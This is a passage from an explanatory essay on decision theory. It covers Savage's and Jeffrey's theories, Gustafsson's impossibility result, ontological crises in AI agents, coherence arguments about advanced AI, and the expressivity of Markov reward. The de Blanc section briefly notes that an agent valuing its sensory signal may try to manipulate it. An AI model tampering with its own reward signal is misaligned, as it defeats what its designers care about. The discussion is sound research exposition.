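inferred probability of B = P(B) × (average gap in value between the prizes if B happens) ÷ (average gap overall)

Here it gives ½ × 12 ÷ 10 = 0.6. The inferred probability of eating alone is ½ × 8 ÷ 10 = 0.4, so the two add up to 1, as probabilities should. Savage was surprised to find that the utilities need no such correction. If we say that an omelette is worth 10 and the chance of company is 60%, we predict all the cook's bets on company correctly, so we can't tell from his choices that we are wrong about what he believes.

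The probabilities agree if the average gap between the prizes is the same whichever event happens. This is plausible for an ordinary lottery, since the number on the winning ticket makes no difference to how much anyone enjoys a car. But we can't check the condition without knowing a good deal about the full problem, which the small world was meant to let us avoid. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in practice, but he admitted that the lack of a usable test was a reason for caution.

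Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, complains that Savage's modern followers treat his theory as the rational way to make every choice, although Savage thought it absurd to apply it outside a small world. The complaint is fair about how people use the theory, but Savage kept the single lifelong decision as the ideal behind his argument, and he needed it to explain what was wrong with a bad small world.

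### Jeffrey's averaging rule

Richard Jeffrey, whose paper *Savage's Omelet* (1976) begins with the same sixth egg, gave up the division into acts, circumstances and outcomes. In his theory, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker helped to develop, preferences rank propositions. "The egg is rotten", "I ring my friend" and "I eat a six-egg omelette" all belong to one ranking, and each has a probability and a value. Coarse propositions get their values from the weighted averaging that we tried on Maurice's "home". For two propositions X and Y that can't both be true, and that don't both have probability 0, the rule is:

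value of (X or Y) = [P(X) × value of X + P(Y) × value of Y] ÷ [P(X) + P(Y)]

Suppose the cook thinks there is a 40% chance that he will eat a six-egg omelette with his friend, a 40% chance that he will eat one alone, and a 20% chance that he will not eat one. The value of a six-egg omelette is then (0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × 8) ÷ 0.8 = 10, as before. Splitting the outcomes further does not change this value. If eating with his friend is worth 14 outdoors and 10 indoors, and each has a 20% chance, the value is (0.2 × 14 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.4 × 8) ÷ 0.8, which is again 10.

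Ringing the friend is now just another proposition. An omelette is worth 11 if he rings and 10 if he doesn't. If he thinks he is as likely to ring as not, and the egg is equally likely to be good either way, the plain "six-egg omelette" is worth 10.5. The coarse outcome has a value again, but that value depends on what he expects to do. To decide whether to ring, he should compare ringing with not ringing and ignore the 10.5. Jeffrey compared acts using the probability of each result given the act. Causal decision theorists disagree, because an act can be a sign of a good result without causing it.

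*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, which compares the two theories, describes another advantage of Jeffrey's theory. Savage's theory requires preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to circumstances, so the cook would have to rank an act that ruins the omelette if the egg is good and produces a six-egg omelette if it is rotten. Jeffrey's theory doesn't require him to rank anything he considers impossible, so the doctor with one kidney also need not consider a fair toss that Ann is certain to win.

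The drawback is that a person's preferences determine her probabilities and utilities less precisely. Suppose the cook is certain he will have a six-egg omelette, and is unsure only whether he will have company. The table gives two descriptions of him.

| Proposition | Probability and value, description A | Probability and value, description B |
|---|---|---|
| He eats it with his friend | 0.5 and 12 | 0.6 and 10 |
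| He eats it alone | 0.5 and 8 | 0.4 and 0 |
| He eats it, with or without company | 1 and 10 | 1 and 6 |

Both columns follow the averaging rule, since 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 8 = 10 and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. They also rank the three propositions in the same order. To get from A to B, we multiply each probability by a tenth of the proposition's value and replace each value v with 30 − 240/v. The same change preserves the ranking and the averaging rule for any finer propositions, as long as their values in A are all above 0. We therefore can't tell from his preferences between propositions whether he thinks the chance of company is 50% or 60%. The columns also differ in the relative gaps between values, since the plain omelette is halfway between the other two in A but not in B.

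We can rule out such alternatives by also asking him which events he thinks are more likely, as the discussion under *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out. Assuming that there is no limit to how good or bad things can get also rules them out, because the change would then give some propositions a negative probability. Both remedies add something to the ranking of propositions that Jeffrey started from.

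### Splitting circumstances without probabilities

Jeffrey's rule depends on probabilities, and people sometimes have none. They might follow the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and treat all the circumstances as equally likely, but then the result depends on how they divide up the circumstances. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, gives an example in which one option is worth 8 in one circumstance and 2 in another, and a rival is worth 1 and 7. The averages are 5 and 4, so the first option wins. If we split the second circumstance into two, the first option's values become 8, 2 and 2, and its rival's become 1, 7 and 7. The averages are now 4 and 5, so the rival wins, although nothing about the options has changed.

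This is the best-known objection to Laplace's rule. Gustafsson replies that it applies to every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities, and proves that no such rule can satisfy all five of these conditions:

- Expansion Consistency: adding an option doesn't change how the options already available compare.
- Pairwise State Symmetry: if only two options are available, and they differ only by swapping their results between two circumstances, neither of which the person thinks more probable, they are equally good.
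- State-Individuation Invariance: splitting a circumstance into two with the same results doesn't change how the options compare.
- The Strong Principle of Statewise Dominance: an option is better than another if its result is at least as good in every circumstance and better in at least one.
- Transitivity: the options compare transitively, as in any preference ordering.

We can follow the proof with bets on whether the cook's friend comes. The cook has no idea how likely that is. Bet A pays 2 if she stays away and 1 if she comes, and bet B pays 1 if she stays away and 2 if she comes, so by symmetry they are equally good. Now we split "she comes" into "she comes by bus" and "she comes on foot", and add a third bet.

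| Bet | She stays away | She comes by bus | She comes on foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A and B are still equally good, because splitting a circumstance is supposed to make no difference. C is the same as B except that the payoffs for her staying away and for her coming on foot are swapped, so B and C are equally good by symmetry. Adding or removing a third bet doesn't affect these comparisons, so A and C are equally good by transitivity. But C should be better than A, because it pays more if she comes by bus and the same otherwise.

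The proof uses symmetry both before and after the split. Someone with definite probabilities avoids the contradiction. If the cook assigns probability 1/2 to his friend staying away, 1/4 to her coming by bus and 1/4 to her coming on foot, A and B are worth 1.5 each and C is worth 1.75. He has no reason to treat B and C as equal, because he thinks she is more likely to stay away than to come on foot.

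Without probabilities, he has to give up one of the conditions. The maximin rule, which judges each option by its worst result, ranks all three bets equally because each pays 1 at worst, so it violates the dominance condition. Binmore considers State-Individuation Invariance indispensable and uses a weaker dominance condition, which applies only when one option pays more in every circumstance. This avoids the contradiction, because C and A pay the same in two of the three circumstances. Gustafsson replies that C has an advantage over A and no disadvantage, which is the reason for accepting dominance. That seems right, and it leaves Binmore with a rule that may rank A and C equally.

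A principled way of dividing up circumstances would also solve the problem. Gustafsson considers counting two circumstances as different only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them, with a rule like Broome's for deciding when outcomes differ. But this would allow almost any split, because some possible option would have different outcomes in the two circumstances. For example, a bet on whether the friend takes the bus has different outcomes if the friend takes the bus and if the friend walks, so these would count as different circumstances.

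### Unpacking an event

Even when people are willing to give probabilities, their judgements can also change with how an event is described. In the 1990s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students how likely it was that a randomly chosen death in the United States had various causes. The average estimate for natural causes was 58%, but the average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%, although these three categories together cover the same deaths.

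Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and that a more detailed description reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. For example, "natural causes" includes cancer, but someone may not think of cancer until the question mentions it.

Jeffrey's rule gives the same value for every partition only if the probabilities of the parts add up to the probability of the whole. Suppose the cook thinks company has a 50% chance, but raises this to 60% after considering the bus and the walk separately. His omelette would then be worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 8 = 10.4 instead of 10. An observer might think he now likes company more, when he has only thought about it in more detail.

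### When the whole model changes

When the cook splits an outcome, he knows which outcome the parts came from. But an agent that replaces its whole model of the world may find that the new outcomes are neither parts nor combinations of the old ones. Researchers in AI alignment call the resulting problem for the agent's values an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. If we define the goal by the movement of atoms, the agent may not know how to apply the goal after learning quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

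An agent could avoid the problem by valuing only its sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what the agent does to the world, and an agent that values a signal may try to manipulate it.

De Blanc proposes translating each state of the new model into states of the old one and using their utilities. The translation may be uncertain. If a new state has a 50% chance of corresponding to an old state worth 1 and a 50% chance of corresponding to one worth 0, its utility is 0.5.

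To find a good translation between the old model and the new one, a computer program looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction. It tests them by translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating the result back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The program runs the same test in the other direction, and also checks whether the two models' predictions of what the agent will observe match. It measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and tries to minimise the total.

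In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best translation from ten runs was as follows.

| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old corridor |
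|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a chance of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other place gets 0, so the agent should walk to the new right end. The old goal doesn't determine this result, though most people would probably expect it. In the four-place corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" were the same place. In the five-place corridor they are different, and an agent that cared about its distance from the left end should stop at place 4. De Blanc's method gives the right end the utility of 1 because it compares places by what the agent can see there and what happens when it moves, and the two right ends match in both respects.

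Other goals don't translate as neatly. If the agent had wanted to stand at place 2 of the old corridor, the same translation would give a utility of 1 to the new place 2 and about 0.5 to place 3. The agent would be half satisfied in the middle of the corridor, although it could only reach or miss its original goal. De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It applies only to models that have a finite number of states and share the same actions and observations, and it takes too much computation for large models.

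### Values without complete worlds

A different response is to stop defining values on a model's most detailed states. Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, criticises the view that an agent's utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. On that view, someone who cares about beauty needs a utility function that can compute beauty from an arrangement of particles. If she later learns that the particles are not fundamental, she needs a new function.

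Demski argues that Jeffrey's theory makes complete descriptions unnecessary. The cook can value "a six-egg omelette with my friend" directly, because he can think about it. He can also split it into indoor and outdoor cases, and split those again, without ever reaching a description that settles everything. At each step, the value of the whole must equal the weighted average of the values of its parts, but he doesn't have to calculate it from the smallest parts up.

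Demski also thinks this approach suits some goals that we can't compute from complete histories. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that searches the agent's history can return 10 when it finds a press, but if there is no press, it will search forever and never return −10. The agent can still value its prospects from day to day. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it will eventually press the button, its prospects are worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the chance falls to 50% after a month of delay, they are worth 0. Pressing the button now is worth 10, so the agent should do so.

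A critical review of the essay argues that these day-to-day values can also be impossible to compute. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button goes down on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can check any day by running the program. But no method can compute the exact probability that the button ever goes down, because that would require knowing the probability that a random program ever stops. The example shows that defining values on events doesn't guarantee that anyone can calculate them, but it doesn't refute Demski, who claims only that an agent can sometimes manage without a computable function on complete histories.

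The reviewer also objects that Demski only hints at how to handle a change of model, because an agent still needs a language for its propositions and a rule for revising their values. In the corridor, the hint is enough for an agent that values "I am at the right end". It can keep that value when a fifth place appears, because it can still see when the proposition is true. But an agent that values "I am at place 4" has to decide whether place 4 meant the end of the corridor or three steps from the start.

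## A paid round trip: preferences over states or over whole histories

A traveller in San Francisco pays $50 for a taxi to San Jose, another $50 to go on to Berkeley, and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If she cares only about which city she is in, each ride shows that she prefers the next city to the one she is leaving. Her preferences then form a cycle, and she has spent $150 to end up where she started. But if she wanted to see San Jose and Berkeley and then come home, as tourists often do, the $150 bought her the trip she wanted.

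Her choices form a cycle if we rank momentary states. If we rank whole histories, she has made only one choice, to take a round trip rather than stay at home or stop on the way, and a single choice can't form a cycle.

The cycle also disappears if a state includes how much money she has. If she sets out with $500, she passes through four different states: San Francisco with $500, San Jose with $450, Berkeley with $400 and San Francisco with $350. An ordering can rank each of these above the one before. This ordering is strange because it ranks San Francisco with $350 above San Francisco with $500. So we can call the trip a mistake only if we assume she would rather keep her money.

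AI alignment researchers have argued about this example because they want to know whether they can conclude from theory alone that a very capable AI system will pursue consistent goals.

### Would a capable agent stop paying?

In *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article for the reference site Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers in the field, told a version of the taxi story that starts in Berkeley. An agent is coherent here if its beliefs and preferences satisfy conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, so that we can describe it as maximising expected utility.

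He argues from the observation that incoherent agents lose things they want. Besides the taxi rides, he uses a version of Allais's gambles. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but they also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose two ten-sided dice produce a number from 00 to 99. A player wins $1 million on 90 to 99 if a switch is set to A, or $5 million on 91 to 99 if it is set to B. With these preferences, she pays a penny to move the switch from A to B. The first die then comes up 9, so the number is in the nineties. Now A gives her $1 million for certain and B gives her a 90% chance of $5 million, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

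Yudkowsky then argues that whatever shapes a capable agent will tend to remove such losses. The agent may notice that it is wasting money and change its habits, or its programmers may notice and change them. A training process that rewards success will also select for agents that waste less. If people can predict such a loss, a much more capable agent can probably detect and avoid it. He concludes that we should not expect to predict any particular incoherence in its behaviour.

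This claim is about how agents look to us. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence would take too much computation for any real agent. He also allows that some designs may escape the argument and that there may be something better than expected utility theory. He grants that people might build a powerful but incoherent system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself. He therefore advises developers not to rely on coherence for safety without a fallback.

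### A utility function for every policy

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, replied to people who concluded from arguments like this that any sufficiently intelligent AI must pursue goals. He pointed out that every possible agent maximises some utility function over histories. For any policy, meaning a rule that gives the agent's action after each history so far, we can define a utility function that gives the agent 1 at each step where it does what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy gets 1 at every step, and one that departs from it gets less, so the policy maximises this utility function.

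A shorter trip shows how little this tells us. On each of two days, a driver offers to take the traveller from the city she is in, San Francisco or San Jose, to the other for $50. She starts in San Francisco and can accept or decline each ride, so there are four possible histories. The last two columns show Shah's utilities for two policies.

| Day 1, day 2 | Where she ends up | What she pays | Utility if her policy is always to ride | Utility if her policy is never to ride |
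|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride, ride | San Francisco | $100 | 2 | 0 |
| Ride, stay | San Jose | $50 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay, ride | San Jose | $50 | 1 | 1 |
| Stay, stay | San Francisco | $0 | 0 | 2 |

We could add a column for any other policy, in which the history that policy produces scores 2 and the other three score less. So knowing that the traveller maximises some utility function over histories doesn't let us rule out any of the four rows. We also can't predict her second day from her first, because some utility function fits each thing she might do. Broome's complaint about Maurice was that transitivity forbids nothing if we can split outcomes without limit. The same complaint applies here, with time as the extra detail.

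The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't require more than this here, because most of its conditions concern lotteries and the table has none. As Shah notes, in a world without chance, an observer who sees one history happen can put it at the top of a transitive ordering.

Shah gives three examples of agents that we wouldn't normally say have goals: a robot that twitches constantly, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. All three maximise some utility function, and nobody can exploit them as the taxi driver exploits the traveller, because it isn't clear that they want anything. They could even be intelligent in one sense, since an agent might contain a very accurate model of the world and never use it to choose an action.

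The grain of the utility function also affects how dangerous a mistake in it would be. People who worry about AI often argue that a powerful agent with a slightly wrong utility function could cause a catastrophe. Shah replies that this depends on the mistake. If a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, wrongly assigning 1 to a history in which someone stubs a toe causes no catastrophe. A mistake about a broad concept, such as whether people care that their experiences are real, is much more serious because it affects a huge number of histories at once. That argument therefore assumes a utility function defined on coarse concepts, and the coherence theorems don't imply that an agent will have one.

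### The book and the song

If utility functions over histories can fit any behaviour, we might try to define coherence over states alone. Richard Ngo compared the two definitions in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Under the first, which uses states, each state has a fixed value, and its utility is that value plus the expected value of the best course of action from then on. An agent is coherent if some assignment of such utilities makes each of its choices the best available. Under the second, the outcomes are complete histories of the universe, and no set of observed choices is incoherent.

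Yudkowsky presents the taxi rides as incoherent, so Ngo infers that Yudkowsky means preferences over states. But no theorem requires preferences to be about states, and many ordinary goals are not. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world at any one moment can't show whether she has succeeded, because the records of earlier years may be missing or forged. Ngo credits Shah with another example, a musician who wants to play a whole great song and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that he had played the rest. People who try to keep promises or act honestly also care about what they do along the way, and a designer who wants an AI service to finish within a fixed time and budget is limiting its activity over a whole period.

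Ngo also points out a problem with states: nobody returns to exactly the same one. When the traveller gets back to San Francisco, she is a few hours older, perhaps sunburnt, and remembers the trip. If these details count, she never faces the same choice twice and can't contradict herself. We usually ignore them. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call this inconsistent, although she now has a memory of refusing as well as the ice cream, which she wouldn't have had if she had accepted at first. The coherence theorems don't require an agent to ignore such a memory.

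The author's goal becomes a preference over states if each state contains a perfect record of the past, but such a state is just a history under another name, and the definition becomes empty again. To keep some content, we have to record only part of the past. Ngo similarly concludes that coherence over states rules anything out only if we group states by the features that people consider important, and the theorems do not supply the grouping. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk about "goal-directedness", which is openly a matter of judgement. He later added a note that he was no longer confident in the two definitions, though he stood by the broad argument.

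### Merging histories that nobody would distinguish

Wei Dai proposed a partition between these two extremes in the discussion that followed Ngo's essay. Its cells are the outcomes that the agent ranks, and two histories share a cell exactly when no optimisation process in our world is likely to distinguish between them. These processes include the ones Yudkowsky had in mind, such as designers correcting a program and agents correcting themselves.

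Suppose a robot twitches twice, each time to the left or to the right. It is hard to imagine anyone caring which of the four possible histories happens, so they form one cell, and a utility function has to give them all the same number. If the robot twitches left and then right, we can no longer explain this by saying that it prefers that sequence to the others.

We can still say that the robot is indifferent and might have done anything. So the partition doesn't rule out the twitching, but it removes the explanation that made the claim about histories empty. If twitching also drains the battery, the owner will care whether the robot twitches. Histories with and without twitching then belong to different cells, and someone who wants the battery to last has a reason to replace the robot with one that keeps still.

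We can treat the traveller's two days the same way. Suppose she and everyone who might influence her care only about where she ends up and how much she has spent. The four histories then form three cells.

| Outcome | Histories in the cell |
|---|---|
| San Francisco, nothing spent | Stay, stay |
| San Jose, $50 spent | Ride, stay; stay, ride |
| San Francisco, $100 spent | Ride, ride |

If she would rather have more money in the same city, the first outcome is better than the third in every ordering she could have. She can still prefer San Jose to both, but she can't be maximising utility if she takes two rides. The claim that she is coherent now excludes one of the four histories. This requires both assumptions. Without the merging, she might be paying for the pleasure of the rides, and without the preference for money, an ordering could put the third outcome first.

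Dai's partition limits the splitting of outcomes, as Broome's rule did for Maurice. But Broome asks which differences give someone a good reason for a preference, while Dai asks which differences anyone is likely to care about. That makes Dai's proposal easier to accept for people who don't think any preference is irrational in itself. It also means that the partition can change with what agents are likely to care about. If tour companies start designing robots that enjoy taxi rides, the description of outcomes should include the rides, and the round trip may then be the best outcome.

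Shah had already answered this kind of repair in his original post. He agrees that nobody would build a superintelligent twitching robot. But that is an empirical fact about the people and processes that build agents, and he thinks the coherence theorems add little once we rely on such facts. He seems right that the content comes from those facts, since the theorems are the same with four histories as with three cells and only the partition has changed. Dai's proposal still shows that Yudkowsky's claim can have definite content. Yudkowsky was writing about agents that strong optimisation has shaped, and we often know something about what their designers and users want.

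### A pressure towards coherence

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks the debate focuses too much on what the theorems logically imply. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), she accepts that any behaviour could be coherent. In her example, someone pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home, and the airline has not tricked them. But even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it may make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others.

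She also argues that behaviour can look coherent when the agent is not. For example, two couples might each be sitting in a parked car. One couple is enjoying sitting there. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will let the car go to the other's choice. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second couple to settle their argument and drive off. Similarly, two agents can behave identically for a while even though only one of them has conflicting preferences.

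Grace's other example is an assistant program that buys a gym membership for its owner. It agrees to pay $5 a week, then upgrades to a $7 membership that includes morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for a membership that excludes the morning classes, and could have had the basic one for $5. An observer could say that the program wanted this exact series of purchases. But if it really has separate preferences for having a membership, having a better one and saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is giving away money it would rather keep, which gives it a reason to change.

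Grace guesses that an agent that corrects itself in this way will probably end up with goals close to the ones it had. If it is willing to trade anything from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red ball, it may settle on exactly twelve, but it is unlikely to come to care strongly about one particular sequence of trades. Grace also expects it to waste less and so have more effect on the world, just as a company that keeps one chief executive gets more done than a company that changes its chief executive every week, each with different plans. If both guesses are right, correction usually makes agents more goal-directed and rarely produces anything like the twitching robot.

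In one of her cases, an agent values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. This is not incoherent, so the agent has no reason of its own to change. But suppose its owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. Together they could have done better, so the owner has a reason to change the agent. The owner's partition ignores the day of the week, which puts pressure on the agent to ignore it too. Dai's proposal depends on this mechanism, but the pressure comes from the owner's interests and would exist even if the agent were perfectly coherent.

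No one knows how strong these pressures are. Grace's *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021), a summary of the debate, lists what an agent needs before it will correct itself. It must be able to detect the conflict and to change its preferences. The likely loss must be big enough to be worth attention. The agent must also see the loss as a reason to change its preferences, since it could instead conclude that losing money is good because each exchange was good. Grace points out that people have existed for hundreds of thousands of years and still give inconsistent answers to Allais's questions.

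Her argument also depends on the agent having internal preferences that we can tell apart from its behaviour. Each person in the two couples plainly has preferences, but it is much less obvious what would count as a preference inside a program, and Grace says in a footnote that this isn't entirely clear to her. She and Shah disagree less than their titles suggest, because their claims can both be true. Shah denies that intelligence alone gives an agent goals, and Grace claims that an agent that already has weak or conflicting goals will tend to pursue them more consistently.

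### Reward for each step

Programmers often need a definite way to specify what an agent should achieve, and many of them use neither bare states nor whole histories. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. A Markov reward function assigns a reward to each step, and this reward depends only on the current state and action. The value of a history is the sum of these rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

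value of a history = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

A liking for taxi rides fits this form easily. If the traveller enjoys each ride as much as she would enjoy having $60, and it costs her $50, each ride leaves her the equivalent of $10 better off. Unlike the claim about histories, this one makes a prediction. If the states are the three cities and the journey has no fixed end, the best action in a city does not depend on how she got there, so she should take the taxi every time she is in San Francisco and keep going round. A tourist who goes round once and then stays at home fits a Markov reward only if riding and staying are equally good for her when she is in San Francisco.

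Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, that we can understand all goals and purposes as maximising the expected sum of such a signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) tests how much a Markov reward can express by considering three ways of specifying a task: listing the acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking histories of a fixed length. Markov rewards can express many tasks of each kind, but the paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

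For example, a commuter spends alternate days in San Francisco and Berkeley, starting in San Francisco, and eats either pizza or noodles each day. Her policy determines what she eats in each city, so she has four policies to choose from. She wants to eat different things in the two cities and doesn't care which she eats where. The table shows the value of the first two days under each policy. The value of the whole history is this amount multiplied by 1/(1 − γ²), a factor that is the same for all four policies.

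| Policy | Value of the first two days | How she ranks it |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza in San Francisco, noodles in Berkeley | pizza(SF) + γ × noodles(B) | Joint first |
| Noodles in San Francisco, pizza in Berkeley | noodles(SF) + γ × pizza(B) | Joint first |
| Pizza in both | pizza(SF) + γ × pizza(B) | Joint last |
| Noodles in both | noodles(SF) + γ × noodles(B) | Joint last |

The first two values add up to the same total as the last two, because each pair contains each of the four rewards once. So the first two can't both be higher than the last two, whatever rewards we choose. The same argument rules out this ranking for two-day histories as well as for policies. Of the 24 ways to rank the four policies without ties, a Markov reward can express only the eight in which the best and worst policies share none of the four rewards.

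Abel and colleagues also gave algorithms that find a suitable reward function or show that none exists. Their running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem, because each comparison between two policies becomes an inequality in which the unknown rewards are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added, and computers can solve large sets of such inequalities efficiently.

Another kind of counterexample shows less about reward. Suppose two policies differ only in what the agent would do in a city it never visits, and the designer accepts only one of them. Both policies produce the same history, so neither reward nor an ordering of histories can separate them. To express this task, the designer has to care about what the agent would do in the unvisited city as well as what it actually does.

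We can give the commuter a suitable reward by adding yesterday's meal to the state. This makes four states instead of two, and she gets a reward of 1 whenever today's meal is different from yesterday's. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that Markov rewards can't express this kind of ranking in a world with two states, and lists several methods that can. One is a reward machine, which keeps track of selected past events and sets the reward accordingly. Another is to add up ordinary rewards and apply a function to the total. If pizza earns 1 and noodles earn 0, the function can give high scores to totals that come from mixing the two and low scores to totals that come from eating only one.

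A third method uses linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the agent eventually visits this city". A history gets 1 if the statement is true of it and 0 otherwise. This can express a wish to visit a city once, which a long-run average of reward can't in general, because a single visit doesn't change an endless average. But with only two possible values, a single statement can't rank three histories from best to worst, while a Markov reward sometimes can. None of these methods covers everything that the others cover.

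Designers can also use several Markov rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that any set of deterministic policies, which never choose actions at random, can be characterised by some collection of Markov rewards. For the commuter, one reward could count pizzas and another noodles, and a policy would be acceptable if it reached a minimum of each. With several rewards, the designer no longer has a single number that makes policies easy to rank.

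Abel's results show that a Markov reward can't express some preferences, and Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, asked which ones it can. They start with preferences over histories and lotteries over histories, and treat one policy as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the histories it leads to are always at least as good. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions guarantee a utility for each history. One more condition guarantees that this utility is the sum of the rewards at each step.

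The extra condition concerns a step t and two possible continuations, A and B. The agent must be indifferent between these lotteries:

- "t and then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ), or B with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- "t and then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ), or A with probability γ/(1 + γ)

If γ is 1, both lotteries are coin tosses. A sum of rewards satisfies the condition, because if "t and then A" is worth r + γ × value of A, and "t and then B" is worth r + γ × value of B, both lotteries have the same expected value, (r + γ × value of A + γ × value of B)/(1 + γ). Bowling and colleagues also prove the converse, that preferences satisfying all five conditions come from a reward for each step and a discount factor that may differ from step to step.

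The commuter violates the extra condition. Let t be eating pizza today, A eating pizza tomorrow and B eating noodles tomorrow. The first lottery gives her either pizza on both days or a single meal of noodles, and the second gives her either pizza followed by noodles or a single meal of pizza. She doesn't care which single meal she gets, but she likes variety, so she prefers the second lottery. The condition fails because today's pizza adds more if she eats noodles tomorrow than if she eats pizza again.

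If we add yesterday's meal to the description of each step, she can satisfy the condition, but only if she cares what the description says about yesterday. She must value the step "noodles today, pizza yesterday" equally whatever step came before it, even one in which she ate noodles. This makes no difference while the description is accurate. But if the description comes from her diary, a false entry earns the same reward as a true one, and she is like the musician who plays the last note and wrongly believes he has played the whole song.

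## Shopping records and paired gambles: grouping goods and grouping decisions

A shopper buys two umbrellas on a rainy day, when umbrellas cost 2 and sunglasses cost 1. On a sunny day the prices are reversed, and she buys two pairs of sunglasses. She spends 4 each time, though two of the other item would have cost only 2. So she seems to prefer the umbrellas to the sunglasses and the sunglasses to the umbrellas.

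Anyone who knows about the weather can see why she did this. An economist with only her receipts may conclude that no preference ordering fits them, depending on how they sort her purchases into goods.

### The generalised axiom and Afriat's theorem

We can learn more from a purchase than from a choice between two options, because the prices show every other bundle the shopper could have afforded. Write p·x for the cost of a bundle x at prices p. Suppose she bought x₁ at prices p₁ and x₂ at prices p₂. If p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, she could have afforded x₂ when she bought x₁, and economists say that x₁ is directly revealed preferred to x₂. If x₂ was strictly cheaper at prices p₁, the preference is strict, because she could have bought x₂ and spent the change on more of something.

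The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out circles of these comparisons in which at least one is strict. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2019), a paper on extending economic theorems to infinite data, states it for any chain of purchases:

if p₁·x₂ ≤ p₁·x₁, p₂·x₃ ≤ p₂·x₂, and so on up to pₖ₋₁·xₖ ≤ pₖ₋₁·xₖ₋₁, then pₖ·x₁ ≥ pₖ·xₖ

The axiom requires that if a chain of comparisons leads from x₁ down to xₖ, then x₁ was not cheaper than xₖ when the shopper bought xₖ. She breaks the axiom with a chain of two. The umbrellas are revealed preferred to the sunglasses because she bought the umbrellas for 4 when the sunglasses cost 2. The axiom therefore requires the umbrellas to cost at least as much as the sunglasses on the sunny day, but the umbrellas cost 2 that day and the sunglasses cost 4.

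A finite record satisfies this axiom exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function fits it. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) gives this form of a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967. The function fits if the shopper could never have afforded a bundle with a higher utility than the one she bought. It has to be increasing because otherwise we could fit any record by supposing that she is indifferent between all bundles.

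The proof in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024), a survey of the field, builds the function from the record. Each purchase t gets a utility uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which works like the extra utility of one more unit of money. For every two purchases i and j, these numbers must satisfy

uᵢ ≤ uⱼ + λⱼ × (pⱼ·xᵢ − pⱼ·xⱼ)

The utility of any bundle x is then the smallest of the values uₜ + λₜ × (pₜ·x − pₜ·xₜ). For our shopper, the utility of two umbrellas would have to be at least 2λ below that of two pairs of sunglasses, using the sunny day's λ, and also at least 2λ above it, using the rainy day's λ, so no numbers can meet both conditions.

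A record that passes usually fits many orderings. Suppose another shopper buys one umbrella and two pairs of sunglasses on the rainy day, and two umbrellas and one pair on the sunny day. She spends 4 each time, and each bundle would have cost 5 on the other day, so she never turned one down for the other. *Revealed Price Preference* (2018) points out that if a record doesn't reveal, directly or through a chain, that one bundle is preferred to a second, some ordering that fits the record ranks the second above the first.

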